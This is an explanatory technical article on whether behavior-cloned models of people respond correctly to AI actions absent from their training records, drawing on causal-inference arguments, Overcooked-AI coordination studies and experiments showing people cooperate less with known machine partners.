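# Whether cloned human models react faithfully to AI actions they have never seen

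## What it means for a human model to react correctly to a new action

A cloned human model is a computer model of a person, trained on records of what people did and used to simulate what people would do. Developers use these models where trials with real people are slow or dangerous. Robot developers train machines with them before those machines share a road or a workspace with people, and developers of AI assistants use them as practice customers. Simulating people becomes difficult when the AI system does something absent from the records. For example, suppose a hospital delivery robot that has never stopped in a doorway stops in one as a nurse comes down the corridor with a trolley. A clone of the nurse has to predict whether, in the next few seconds, she will wait, squeeze past, shove the robot aside, or turn round and take another route.

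A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Behavior cloning* produces a policy for a person by supervised learning, using records of what the person did in many situations to fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) shows that in the ideal case, with unlimited records, a flexible enough model and perfect fitting, the clone equals P(human action | history). This is the frequency with which people in the records took each action after a given history, where "history" means everything on record up to that moment, including what the robot has just done. The result holds only for histories that appear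 in the records, because the fitting does not constrain the clone on any others.

To simulate more than one moment, the engineer runs the simulation in turns. In each turn, the robot's policy picks an action, the clone picks a response, the environment advances one step, and the outcome is added to the history for the next turn. The resulting simulated sequence is a *rollout*.

An *intervention*, written do(action), sets the agent's action from outside, regardless of what would usually have led to it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show why interventions need their own notation. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in records of the expert's play, P(prize | box 1) = 1. If someone who doesn't know where the prize is opens box 1, the probability of a prize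 is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. A model that treats its own uninformed choice as if it were the expert's becomes certain of a prize whichever box it picks.

The simulated doorway raises the same issue. Behavior cloning estimates how people acted after histories that happened to contain a stop. The simulation needs to know how people act when someone makes the robot stop. A clone has a *faithful reaction* to the stop when the two agree:

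P_clone(response | history, stop) = P_people(response | history, do(stop))

People's reactions and the clone's reactions are both distributions. If seven in ten nurses would wait and three would squeeze past, a faithful clone waits 70% of the time and squeezes past 30% of the time. A clone that always waits is wrong, even though waiting is the best single guess.

### Why a good score on the records is weak evidence

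Developers usually judge a clone on held-out records, which are data they kept out of training. A good score shows that the clone predicts people well in situations from the same source as the training data, but the clone can still behave badly once it starts to act.

De Haan and colleagues give the standard illustration. A clone learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly, the clone learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well but drives badly. They also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a realistic driving game. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving in the game, it had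 about twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4.

Matching the overall distribution of human behavior also doesn't show that a model will react correctly to a new action. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight models of motorway drivers and compared each with real traffic on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. A plain behavior-cloned network came closest, with an average divergence from the human distributions of 0.03, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the three hand-written traffic rules. Yet in simulation the network had a crash rate of 63%, while the hand-written rules almost never crashed.

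These are failures of the clone's own driving, and a clone could pass all such tests and still misjudge a new partner. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tests reactions to a new partner more directly, using simulated users of coding agents (AI programs that write software on request). The simulators are language models working from instructions, so they are not clones in the strict sense, but the same distinction applies between reproducing a person's behavior and reacting correctly to a new partner. One simulator, which works from a conditional script of the user's own messages, scored 51.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies, close to the best score of 53.2. The researchers also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat whatever the real user had objected to and one told to avoid it. If the simulated user reacts sensibly, the agent that avoids the objectionable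 actions should do better. That agent won 55.6% of comparisons with the scripted simulator, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 66.3% with the researchers' own simulator. This test is still indirect, because there is no record of what the real user would have written to a different agent.

### Three conditions

A clone's P(human action | history) correctly predicts the human's response to do(agent action) when three conditions hold, and all three are necessary.

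*Coverage* means the records contain the agent's action in situations like the one in the simulation. If nothing ever stopped in a doorway while a nurse approached, there are no recorded reactions from which the clone could learn how often nurses respond in each way.

There must also be no *hidden common cause*, something unrecorded that influenced both the partner's action and the person's response. Suppose porters stop in doorways when they hear an emergency call, nurses who hear the same call start running, and the cameras don't record sound. A clone of the nurses would learn that a stopped porter makes people run. In Ortega and colleagues' game, the hidden common cause is the location of the prize.

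Finally, the *response rule must stay the same* when the partner's identity or policy changes. The rule changes if, for example, a nurse who says "excuse me" to a porter pushes a robot instead, or if a nurse who learns that the robot stops in every doorway starts avoiding its corridor.

Causal inference normally requires both coverage (positivity) and the absence of hidden common causes (exchangeability). Yu proves that these are separate problems. If either condition fails, two worlds can produce identical records but respond differently to an intervention, so plentiful records of an action do not make up for a missing variable. Yu's analysis assumes that the environment stays the same between recording and use, so it does not cover changes in the people themselves. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) distinguishes interventions that change only how often each input occurs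 from those that change the mechanism behind the outcome.

Some modelers assume a stable response rule. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assumes that a user's next message depends only on the conversation so far, whichever assistant is on the other side. This is fairly reasonable, because a long history carries evidence about the partner. If the record shows the robot stopping in five doorways, the clone can learn the nurse's growing impatience. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports that a clone's predictions improved when its input included the past actions of both the human and the AI player. But in the driving results above, which also came from adding history, better predictions accompanied worse driving. Logs also leave out what the nurse heard about the robot elsewhere, such as in the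 canteen.

Which condition is most in doubt depends on who was there when the records were made.

Records with *no agent*, such as corridor footage from before the robot arrived, cover none of the robot's actions. The modeler has to decide what to treat the robot as, perhaps a parked trolley or a person standing still, and the clone's reaction follows from that decision.

With *a human partner*, coverage may be quite good, since people do stop in doorways. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) uses records of this kind, from pairs of people playing a cooperative video game. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues also learn how people hand over objects from recordings of 13 pairs of people, then pair the resulting models with a simulated robot. This approach assumes that people treat a machine as they treat each other. Hidden common causes are also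 likely, because two people in a room respond to glances and remarks that a log of positions leaves out.

Records with *an earlier AI agent* at least show people responding to an AI. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe the usual practice with simulated users, in which developers collect logs of people talking to a deployed assistant, train a simulator on them and use it to test the next assistant. If the old agent chose its actions from the logged history alone, nothing unrecorded can have influenced them, which rules out a hidden common cause of the agent's actions and the users' reactions. The weakness of these records is coverage. An agent with settled habits leaves records of little else, and its users may have grown used to those habits.

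### A clone that is right 98% of the time

Suppose the records hold 10,000 steps of people moving around a partner, and in 200 of them the partner stops in a doorway. The clone predicts the person's response wrongly in all 200 and correctly in the other 9,800. It scores 98% on the records, which most developers would be happy with.

A new robot stops in doorways in 40% of steps. The clone is wrong on those steps and right on the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. Only the mix of partner actions has changed, not the clone or the people.

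An evaluator who knew the new robot's habits could have calculated this in advance by reweighting the old records. Each doorway step would count 0.40/0.02 = 20 times, and each other step 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61 times. The 200 errors would then count as 4,000 and the 9,800 successes as 6,000, giving a score of 60%.

Mittal and Gupta measured an effect of this kind in a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. Their experiment involves no human model, but it isolates the shift because they held both the predictor and the physics fixed. They attached to each prediction a margin of error that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. When they changed the mix from mostly small arm movements to mostly large ones, the margins contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time. Reweighting brought this back to about 91%, but it did so by widening the margins, not by changing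 the predictions. At the strongest shift, 500 calibration examples provided only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also requires every action to occur somewhere in the old data, because the weight divides by the action's old frequency.

The 60% figure is for single steps that each start from a real history. In a rollout, a wrong response becomes part of the history for the next step. Yu bounds the resulting difference. If two policies differ by at most ε in every history that either can reach, then the probabilities they give to any outcome over T steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 2% and 50 steps, the bound is about 64%. It doesn't apply to the clone in the example at that ε, because the clone's 2% error is an average over the records and its error in the doorway is total.

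### When the action never occurs

The 200 doorway steps at least gave the developer something to learn from. Remove them, and consider two clones that agree everywhere except in the doorway:

- Clone A gives a 90% chance that the nurse waits and 10% that she squeezes past.
- Clone B gives a 10% chance that she waits and 90% that she squeezes past.

Behavior cloning picks the model that gives the recorded responses the highest probability, which means the highest sum of log P(response | history) over all recorded steps. No recorded step includes a stop in a doorway, so no term involves the point on which A and B disagree, and their totals are identical. Held-out records from the same source cannot distinguish them either.

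Collecting more of the same data does not help. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves more generally that when a policy never takes an action, data from that policy do not determine the action's effects, however large the sample. The remaining options are to try the action, which here means having the robot stop in some doorways and watching what happens, or to make an assumption that ties the unseen case to recorded ones, such as "people treat a stopped robot like a parked trolley".

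Every working clone makes some assumption of the second kind, usually without stating it. A trained network will output probabilities for the doorway stop even if its training data contains none. Those probabilities come from the network's design and from training situations that resemble the stop, and they may be good. The 2019 study of the cooperative game had only about 16 games per layout, so its clones used hand-designed features to help them generalize. Whether such features still predict how people react to a new kind of partner depends on the people, and the records cannot confirm it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about driving in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, since driving logs hold outcomes only for maneuvers the car made. They ask anyone who makes claims about the outcomes of other maneuvers to state the causal assumptions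 and, where possible, support them with controlled experiments or interactive simulation.

The question matters for impact penalties, which reduce an AI agent's reward when it changes the world relative to a reference state. Some of these penalties find the reference state by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the agent was always busy in the records, the clone has never seen it do nothing, and a wrong reaction to that inaction alters which changes the agent is penalized for.

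## Overcooked-AI: clones of human teammates meet new AI partners

Much of what researchers know about clones and AI partners comes from Overcooked-AI, a cooking game. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, along with the recorded games and clones that others have used since. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers use Overcooked to study how AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They still test agents with clones built from the 2019 records.

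Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI teammate needs a model of people. Programs that beat human experts at games such as Go had trained by *self-play*, or playing against copies of themselves. This is fairly safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help. In the paper's small example, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so a partner's unexpected mistake hurts. An agent that relies on its partner to make the best choice expects 8 points and gets 1.

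The researchers used the clones only as a tool for studying this. But they tested similar agents first with a clone and then with real people, so their results are also evidence about whether the clone reacts as people do.

### The game and the records

Two players control cooks in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. On every step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them, for example by putting an onion on a counter.

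There are five kitchens, or layouts:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space in which the players easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* places one player better for filling pots and the other better for delivering soup.
- *Coordination Ring* makes both players travel round a ring, so they have to settle on a direction.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the players so that neither can serve a soup alone.
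- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a central counter, which is less obvious than carrying them round it.

The researchers recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early or scored roughly below what one person could earn alone. That left between 12 games (Forced Coordination) and 17 games (Asymmetric Advantages) per layout. Each layout had about 18,000 steps of play.

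The filter on low scores probably affected coverage. If one player does nothing, the pair scores about as much as one person playing alone. So the filter would tend to remove games with an inactive partner, and a clone has to simulate that situation when a penalty uses a no-action baseline.

### Two clones from one set of games

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues divided the games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. They used the first clone, *BC* (behavior cloning), as a practice partner for agents. The second, *H_Proxy* (human proxy), stood in for real people in tests of the agents. Because the two clones were trained on separate games, an agent trained with BC would still face an unfamiliar partner in the test.

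Both clones were small neural networks with two layers of 64 units. They received 64 hand-designed features of the kitchen's current state instead of the raw picture. Most of these gave the positions, relative to the player, of things such as the other cook, the nearest onion and dish, the serving counter and the pots, with separate entries for empty, partly filled, cooking and ready pots. Others gave the player's own location and orientation, and whether an empty counter was next to the player.

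The researchers trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand. They chose an H_Proxy that scored slightly higher than BC because they expected real people to outplay their clones. Paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones performed about as well as an average person on the first three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The clones also tended to get stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that makes a clone take a random action when it has been stuck in the same position for three or more consecutive steps. As far as they could tell, this changed the clones' behavior only in the intended way.

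The random-move rule is a reasonable fix for a practice partner, but it's a problem for anyone studying how people react to being blocked. If an agent stands in a corridor for long enough, the clone's next move is drawn at random instead of coming from the records. A real person might wait for the agent to move or go round the other way.

### Results with the clones

The main comparison involved three kinds of agent. The first, the self-play agent, practiced with itself. The second came from *population-based training*, in which three agents practiced with one another and altered copies of the best periodically replaced the worst. The third practiced with BC and learned by trial and error which actions earned the most reward. On most layouts, this clone-trained agent began with self-play and gradually switched to practicing with BC, because agents that practiced with a competent clone from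 the start tended to leave the work to it.

Each agent then played 400-step games with H_Proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves, but with H_Proxy they struggled to match the score BC got in their place. The clone-trained agent did better than both, but worse than an agent trained with H_Proxy itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between BC and H_Proxy, although both were made by the same procedure from the same pool of games. They expect BC to be closer to H_Proxy than to a real person.

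The experiments also included *planning*, in which the agent searches ahead through possible moves instead of learning from practice. The search was too slow to run on more than two layouts. A planner with an exact copy of H_Proxy performed well. A planner that used BC to predict H_Proxy's moves did much worse, because the planner and H_Proxy often got stuck until the end of the game in loops that earned little or nothing.

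The loops arose because every player took its single most probable action instead of sampling from its distribution, a choice the researchers made to keep the search computationally feasible. The kitchen is also deterministic, so if the players return to an earlier state, they repeat everything that followed it.

For example, suppose the planner predicts that its partner will step left, but H_Proxy steps right. They block each other and both back off, which returns the kitchen to its earlier state. The planner then makes the same wrong prediction, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. With an exact copy of H_Proxy, the planner would find that this sequence earns no reward and choose another.

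Real people don't behave deterministically, so this failure is weak evidence about how well the planner would work with them. It does show a practical drawback of a clone that always gives the most likely response, since some variation in its moves would have ended the loop.

### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues next recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of the three kinds of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two on three layouts and about as high as the better of them on the remaining two. On some layouts, people playing with it scored significantly higher than pairs of people.

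Agent type had an effect across the layouts (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent outperformed the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

The evidence is weaker for any single layout. A peer reviewer of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* noted that the error bars overlapped on all but two layouts. Another reviewer pointed out that people seemed to have played the layouts in a fixed order, so differences between layouts could partly reflect practice.

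The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers left out 41 games, including those in which participants tested the AI's limits instead of cooking. When they analyzed all the data, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one (p < .01), but its advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = .06). They give p < .01 for the overall effect in this analysis, but their reported statistic, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p of about .018.

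So practicing with a clone did help the AI play with real people, but Carroll and colleagues observe that the advantage was smaller than in simulation. They guess that this is because people learned what their particular partner did and changed their own play to suit it, which H_Proxy could not do.

The paper describes a case in Cramped Room. After picking up a soup, the self-play and population-trained agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person was standing in the way and another route was open. People learned this and stayed out of the way. This kind of adaptation would mainly raise the scores of agents with rigid habits, because people had less need to adapt to the clone-trained agent. The paper labels these observations as speculation.

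The explanation is plausible, but at least two other things could have narrowed the gap. H_Proxy resembled the clone-trained agent's practice partner, so the simulated test favored that agent. The researchers also improved the agents' training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people, so the two sets of scores come from somewhat different agents.

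One way to check for adaptation would be to compare scores from the beginning and end of each game. If people were learning the self-play agent's habits, they should score more with it toward the end. The published comparisons use average reward per game, which cannot show this.

### Why the clones could not adapt

If people did adapt, the clones could not, for two reasons. The records contained no AI partner, so they had no examples of people adjusting to a cook that takes the same route every time. The clones' input also described only the current state of the kitchen, so apart from the rule for getting unstuck, a clone's behavior could not depend on whether its partner had blocked a corner once or ten times.

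Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation, saying that they modeled human play as stationary when people in fact learn during a game. A clone without memory estimates P(action | current state), which averages over all the histories that could have led to that state:

P(action | state) = Σ P(history | state) × P(action | state, history)

This average would hide adaptation even in ideal records. Suppose the researchers had recorded many people playing with the self-play agent, and each person met it at the same corner ten times in a game, always in the same state. Everyone blocks the agent the first three times and stays clear the other seven. A clone trained on these records would have a 30% chance of blocking it at every meeting. That is the correct average, but the recorded people always block at the first meeting and never at the tenth.

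The average also depends on the length of the game. With 20 meetings instead of ten, people who had learned to stay clear would block the agent three times, or 15% of the time, while the clone would still block it 30% of the time.

Giving the clone a memory but keeping the original records would solve a different part of the problem, because the clone could learn how people adapt to other people. But when two people play together, one of them usually gives way after a collision or two. A clone trained only on such games might keep blocking the agent for longer than a person would, as if the agent would eventually give way. Whether it did would depend on how much people treat an inflexible machine like a stubborn human, and we can't learn that from records of people playing together.

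The paper suggests both giving the model a memory and retraining it on new human-AI games, but neither would be enough alone. Carroll and colleagues also point out that an agent that practices with the BC model cannot learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the model never adapts.

### How well the clones predicted people

The user study also produced evidence in the clones' favor. Carroll and colleagues measured how well different models predicted each action people took in their games with AI agents. The clones did reasonably well, and far better than the self-play and population-trained agents. None of these AI partners appeared in the clones' training records, so at least part of what the clones had learned about people carried over to games with new partners.

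The measure was cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the action the person took). Lower is better, and a confident wrong prediction raises the score sharply. The researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid numerical problems. This mostly helped the self-play and population-trained agents, which were the most often confidently wrong, so it did not create the clones' lead.

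Still, it is easy to model people better than a self-play agent does, since that agent in effect predicts that everyone plays as it does. According to the paper's introduction, the clones' predictive power is much poorer for real people. The score also averages over all the AI partners and all the steps, and many steps have little to do with the partner. For example, someone carrying an onion toward an empty pot usually keeps walking, whoever the other cook is.

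An invented example shows how much an average like this can conceal. In a 400-step game, suppose a person has to react to something unusual the agent does on 20 steps:

| Model | Probability given to the person's action on the 380 ordinary steps | Probability on the 20 reaction steps | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with good reactions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Clone with bad reactions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
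| Self-play agent as a model of people | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The clone with bad reactions scores almost as well as the one with good reactions, and both score far better than the self-play agent. Yet those 20 steps may decide whether the pair delivers another soup. The score also doesn't measure how errors build up in a rollout, because each prediction started from a situation that a real person and a real agent had reached.

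### Later tests of the same clones

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, compared the clones with the human games they were trained on. For each game on three layouts, they calculated what share of the onions a player put into pots and what share of the soups the player delivered. The clones' games covered only a small part of the range found in the human games.

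Training one model without memory on many people's games could produce this result. If half of the players make every delivery and the other half make none, a clone of the whole group tends to make about half the deliveries in every game, which none of the real players did.

The same paper contains a case in which clones and people disagreed about two agents. One came from the researchers' own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which gives practice partners hidden preferences, such as a liking for one ingredient. The other came from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which encourages variety among practice partners but has all of them pursue the game's own score. On Counter Circuit, the two agents performed about equally with the clones:

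| Partner | HSP agent | MEP agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 clone, agent in first position | 107.4 | 108.8 |
| 2019 clone, agent in second position | 106.6 | 111.1 |
| Script that keeps putting dishes on counters | 78.5 | 53.0 |
| Real people | over 155 | over 134 |

When paired with people, the HSP agent earned about 20 points more per game, the value of one soup. It was better at passing onions across the central counter, but its scores with the clones didn't reflect that skill. The HSP agent also scored higher when paired with a crude script that covers the counters with dishes. The script does things that the clones rarely do, though it isn't a realistic model of anyone.

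These numbers warrant some caution because only 12 people played each layout, and Yu and colleagues let them explore the agents' behavior before the scored games. The researchers also slowed both agents equally for human players, inserting seven idle steps before each agent step, but a slower partner may change which strategies work best.

Clones and real people sometimes agree on which agent is best. When Zhang and colleagues compared their own agent with earlier ones, it came first both with clones built from the 2019 records and with 73 real people, although the people played only two of the five layouts. Tests with clones may identify the best of several agents even if the clones don't respond to any of them as people would, particularly if one agent is better all round.

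Gaps in a clone can also carry over to the agents that practice with it. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including those trained with clones. When a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, even in Cramped Room. They stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. This suggests that practice with BC was not enough to prepare an agent for ordinary human variety. It doesn't show that BC caused the failures, because the observations were informal, without counts, and self-play agents failed in the same way.

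### The comparison the 2019 study did not make

Carroll and colleagues measured how much reward each pair earned and how well the clones predicted people on average. They did not have an agent take a specific new action and compare the clone's responses with those of real people. They wanted to build better teammates, and reward is a sensible measure of that.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), a later project with several of the same researchers, used tests of roughly the right form, but to test the AI agent rather than the human model. Each test fixes the situation and the partner's behavior, then checks whether the agent responds sensibly. In one test the partner stops moving, and the agent should take over its tasks. In another the agent is blocking its partner's path, and should get out of the way. None of the agents the researchers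 trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall. Scores on these tests had little to do with average reward, so the tests revealed problems that the usual measure missed.

To test a clone, researchers would instead fix the agent's behavior and record how the human partner responds. In Cramped Room, they could have the agent carry a soup into a person's path and not move aside, record the person's next few moves, and run the clone from the same state. Repeating this later in the game would show whether people change their response while the clone does not.

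Unlike in the tests by Knott and colleagues, no response would count as correct in advance, so the researchers would need enough people to estimate how often each response occurs. With 60 people, the number in the 2019 study, an observed frequency of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That would be precise enough to detect a clone that gives way 30% of the time when people do so 70% of the time, but not one that is off by five points.

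## How people change when they know their partner is a machine

The 2019 Overcooked clones were trained on games between two people, while the 60 people in the user study knew that their partner was an AI. If that knowledge alone changes how people respond, a clone can perfectly imitate the players in the original games and still react to the AI differently from how people would.

The user study in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* hints that people behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. Carroll and colleagues looked through the games by hand and found many in which the participant wasn't really trying to cook, but mostly watched the AI and interfered with it, for instance by getting in its way. In an appendix, they guess that participants did this because they knew they were playing with an AI and wanted to "push the boundaries" to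 see where it would break.

The researchers left these games out of their main analysis. They excluded 41 games in total, or about one in seven if everyone finished all five layouts. The 41 also include games that ended early or in which the person did nothing, and the appendix doesn't give separate counts.

Of the removed games, 15 were with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent. If people had obstructed the AI out of frustration with its rigid habits, the clone-trained agent should have had the fewest. The fairly even spread fits the researchers' guess better, but the numbers are small, and no group played with the same agents while believing them to be human. The games between two people can't serve as a comparison either, because the filter on low scores probably removed pairs in which one player obstructed the other.

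### What the filter does to a human model

Removing these games makes sense in a study of how well an AI works with people who are trying to cook. It causes trouble if someone then trains a human model on what is left, because the clone learns

P(response | history, the game passed the filter)

and the researchers chose which games passed partly by looking at the responses.

Suppose the agent has to get past a corner once in each of 300 games. In 259 games the person blocks it 10% of the time, and in the other 41 the person is testing it and blocks it 90% of the time. The true rate is (259 × 0.10 + 41 × 0.90)/300, or about 21%. If the 41 testing games are filtered out, a clone trained on the rest blocks the agent only 10% of the time, and the error won't show up in held-out games that went through the same filter.

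Keeping every game isn't obviously right either. Someone playing an online game for a few minutes may test an AI more than a nurse who passes the same robot every day would. A developer could model the testers as a separate group and vary their share in the simulation.

### The same move from a person and from a machine

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that a partner is a machine by keeping the partner's actions the same and changing only what people believe about the partner. They usually use simple economic games played for small sums. People often cooperate less when they know the partner is artificial, an effect researchers call the *machine penalty*. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls this a recurrent finding.

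*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments of this kind. The Trust game is the most useful for judging a clone, because the second player responds to a move that has already happened. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player to decide. If trusted, the second player either shares, giving both players 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing.

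In this experiment, 403 people played in one role or the other, with either a human or an AI. The AI trusted as often as human first players did. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, the results were:

P(share | partner trusted, partner is human) = 55/73, or 75%

P(share | partner trusted, partner is an AI) = 26/77, or 34%

A clone trained on the games between two people would predict 75% in both cases. More games of that kind would reduce the standard error, from about 5 percentage points with 73 observations to about half a point with 7,300, but the prediction would still be wrong by about 41 points when the partner is an AI.

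Before learning the first player's move, second players were about as likely to expect trust from an AI (83%) as from a human (79%). Karpus and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person. In another of their games, played by 326 people, 43% returned a clear act of kindness from a human and 22% returned one from an AI. People who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than those who exploited a human.

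The label mattered less when people had nothing to gain by exploiting their partner. First players in the Trust game trusted humans and AIs about equally often (74% and 78%). In the Stag Hunt, where a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too, cooperation rates were 86% with a human and 80% with an AI, a difference that was not significant.

These results don't explain the obstruction in Overcooked. The two cooks share every reward, so a person who blocks the AI loses points too. The researchers guess that people blocked it out of curiosity, and a game with two buttons and one decision gives people little chance to act on curiosity.

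### Separating the label from the partner's play

A real AI usually differs from a human partner both in how it plays and in what people call it. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) varied the two independently. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About half played with another person and half with a learning algorithm. Within each group, the researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

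This design makes it possible to split the total change in cooperation into two parts:

P(cooperate | AI's play, machine label) − P(cooperate | human play, human label)

= [P(cooperate | AI's play, human label) − P(cooperate | human play, human label)]

\+ [P(cooperate | AI's play, machine label) − P(cooperate | AI's play, human label)]

The first bracket is the effect of the partner's play and the second is the effect of the label, and in this experiment they had opposite signs. Averaged over both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with the algorithm and 41% of the time with a human, so the algorithm was slightly better at encouraging cooperation. Revealing that the algorithm was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than canceled that advantage. Someone who compared only openly artificial partners with openly human ones would see the net difference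 and could easily underestimate both effects.

The early rounds give the clearest comparison because the researchers could group people by what the partner had done so far. The label had no significant effect in the first round. In rounds two and three, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human who had made the same moves. In the regression for round two, the coefficient was 0.47 for a human label and 0.98 for a partner who had cooperated in round one, so the label counted for about half as much as the partner's action.

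Later in the game the two effects become harder to separate, because the algorithm learns from the person. When people knew it was a bot they defected more, which lowered its expected payoffs and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Similarly, if the clone in a rollout ignores the label and cooperates too readily in round two, a learning agent will adapt to a person who is more cooperative than the real one.

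Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the gap persisted through all 50 rounds, so experience with the partner did not make people disregard the label. The researchers also told 190 people that players do better when they treat the bot as a human, but these people behaved essentially the same as those who hadn't received the advice.

### Language models as partners

In the experiments above, cooperating less with a machine usually hurt nobody else. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants. In the conditions that disclosed the AI's involvement, people stated what they would do if the other person decided and what they would do if ChatGPT decided:

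| Decision | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |

All three differences were significant, including the Stag Hunt difference, which was the same size as the gap the 2021 experiment found in a much smaller sample. Asking people for both answers may have encouraged them to give different ones. The explanation may also differ from that of the 2021 experiments, because participants here rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people.

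Participants showed no drop when they didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. This suggests that people change less when they suspect a machine is involved than when they know it is. A clone trained on ordinary online conversations may therefore react as people would when they only suspect they are dealing with an AI, but not once the AI discloses what it is.

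Conversation can remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. People cooperated with it in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. The last figure was about 8 percentage points higher than among people who chatted with a human partner before every round, but the difference was only borderline significant and was no longer detectable in the last three games.

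People cooperated at about the same average rate with the AI as with a human, but they used different strategies. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move (an estimated 40%). With the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared, and the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the partner did (40%, against 15% with a human). A clone trained on the human pairs would get the rate of cooperation with the AI roughly right. But if a developer then simulated an AI that defects, the clone might retaliate where real people would keep cooperating.

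These strategy estimates are somewhat uncertain because cooperation was so common that people rarely had a defection to respond to. The experiment also doesn't show whether the label or the AI's play caused the change. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and seldom defected first, and people may stop tracking the moves of any partner that reliable. If so, a clone with a memory could learn this behavior from records that include enough equally reliable humans.

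### Where people treat machines like people

The clearest null result comes from a group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put in a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. With 236 people in the final sample, the researchers could rule out that the label changed average contributions by more than 5 tokens in either direction, although they had not preregistered that test.

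Players in this game saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. Its strategy also made little difference, even when it contributed nothing. A clone trained on all-human groups would probably do well here. The result is less relevant to a robot blocking a doorway, because a person can see exactly which machine is in the way.

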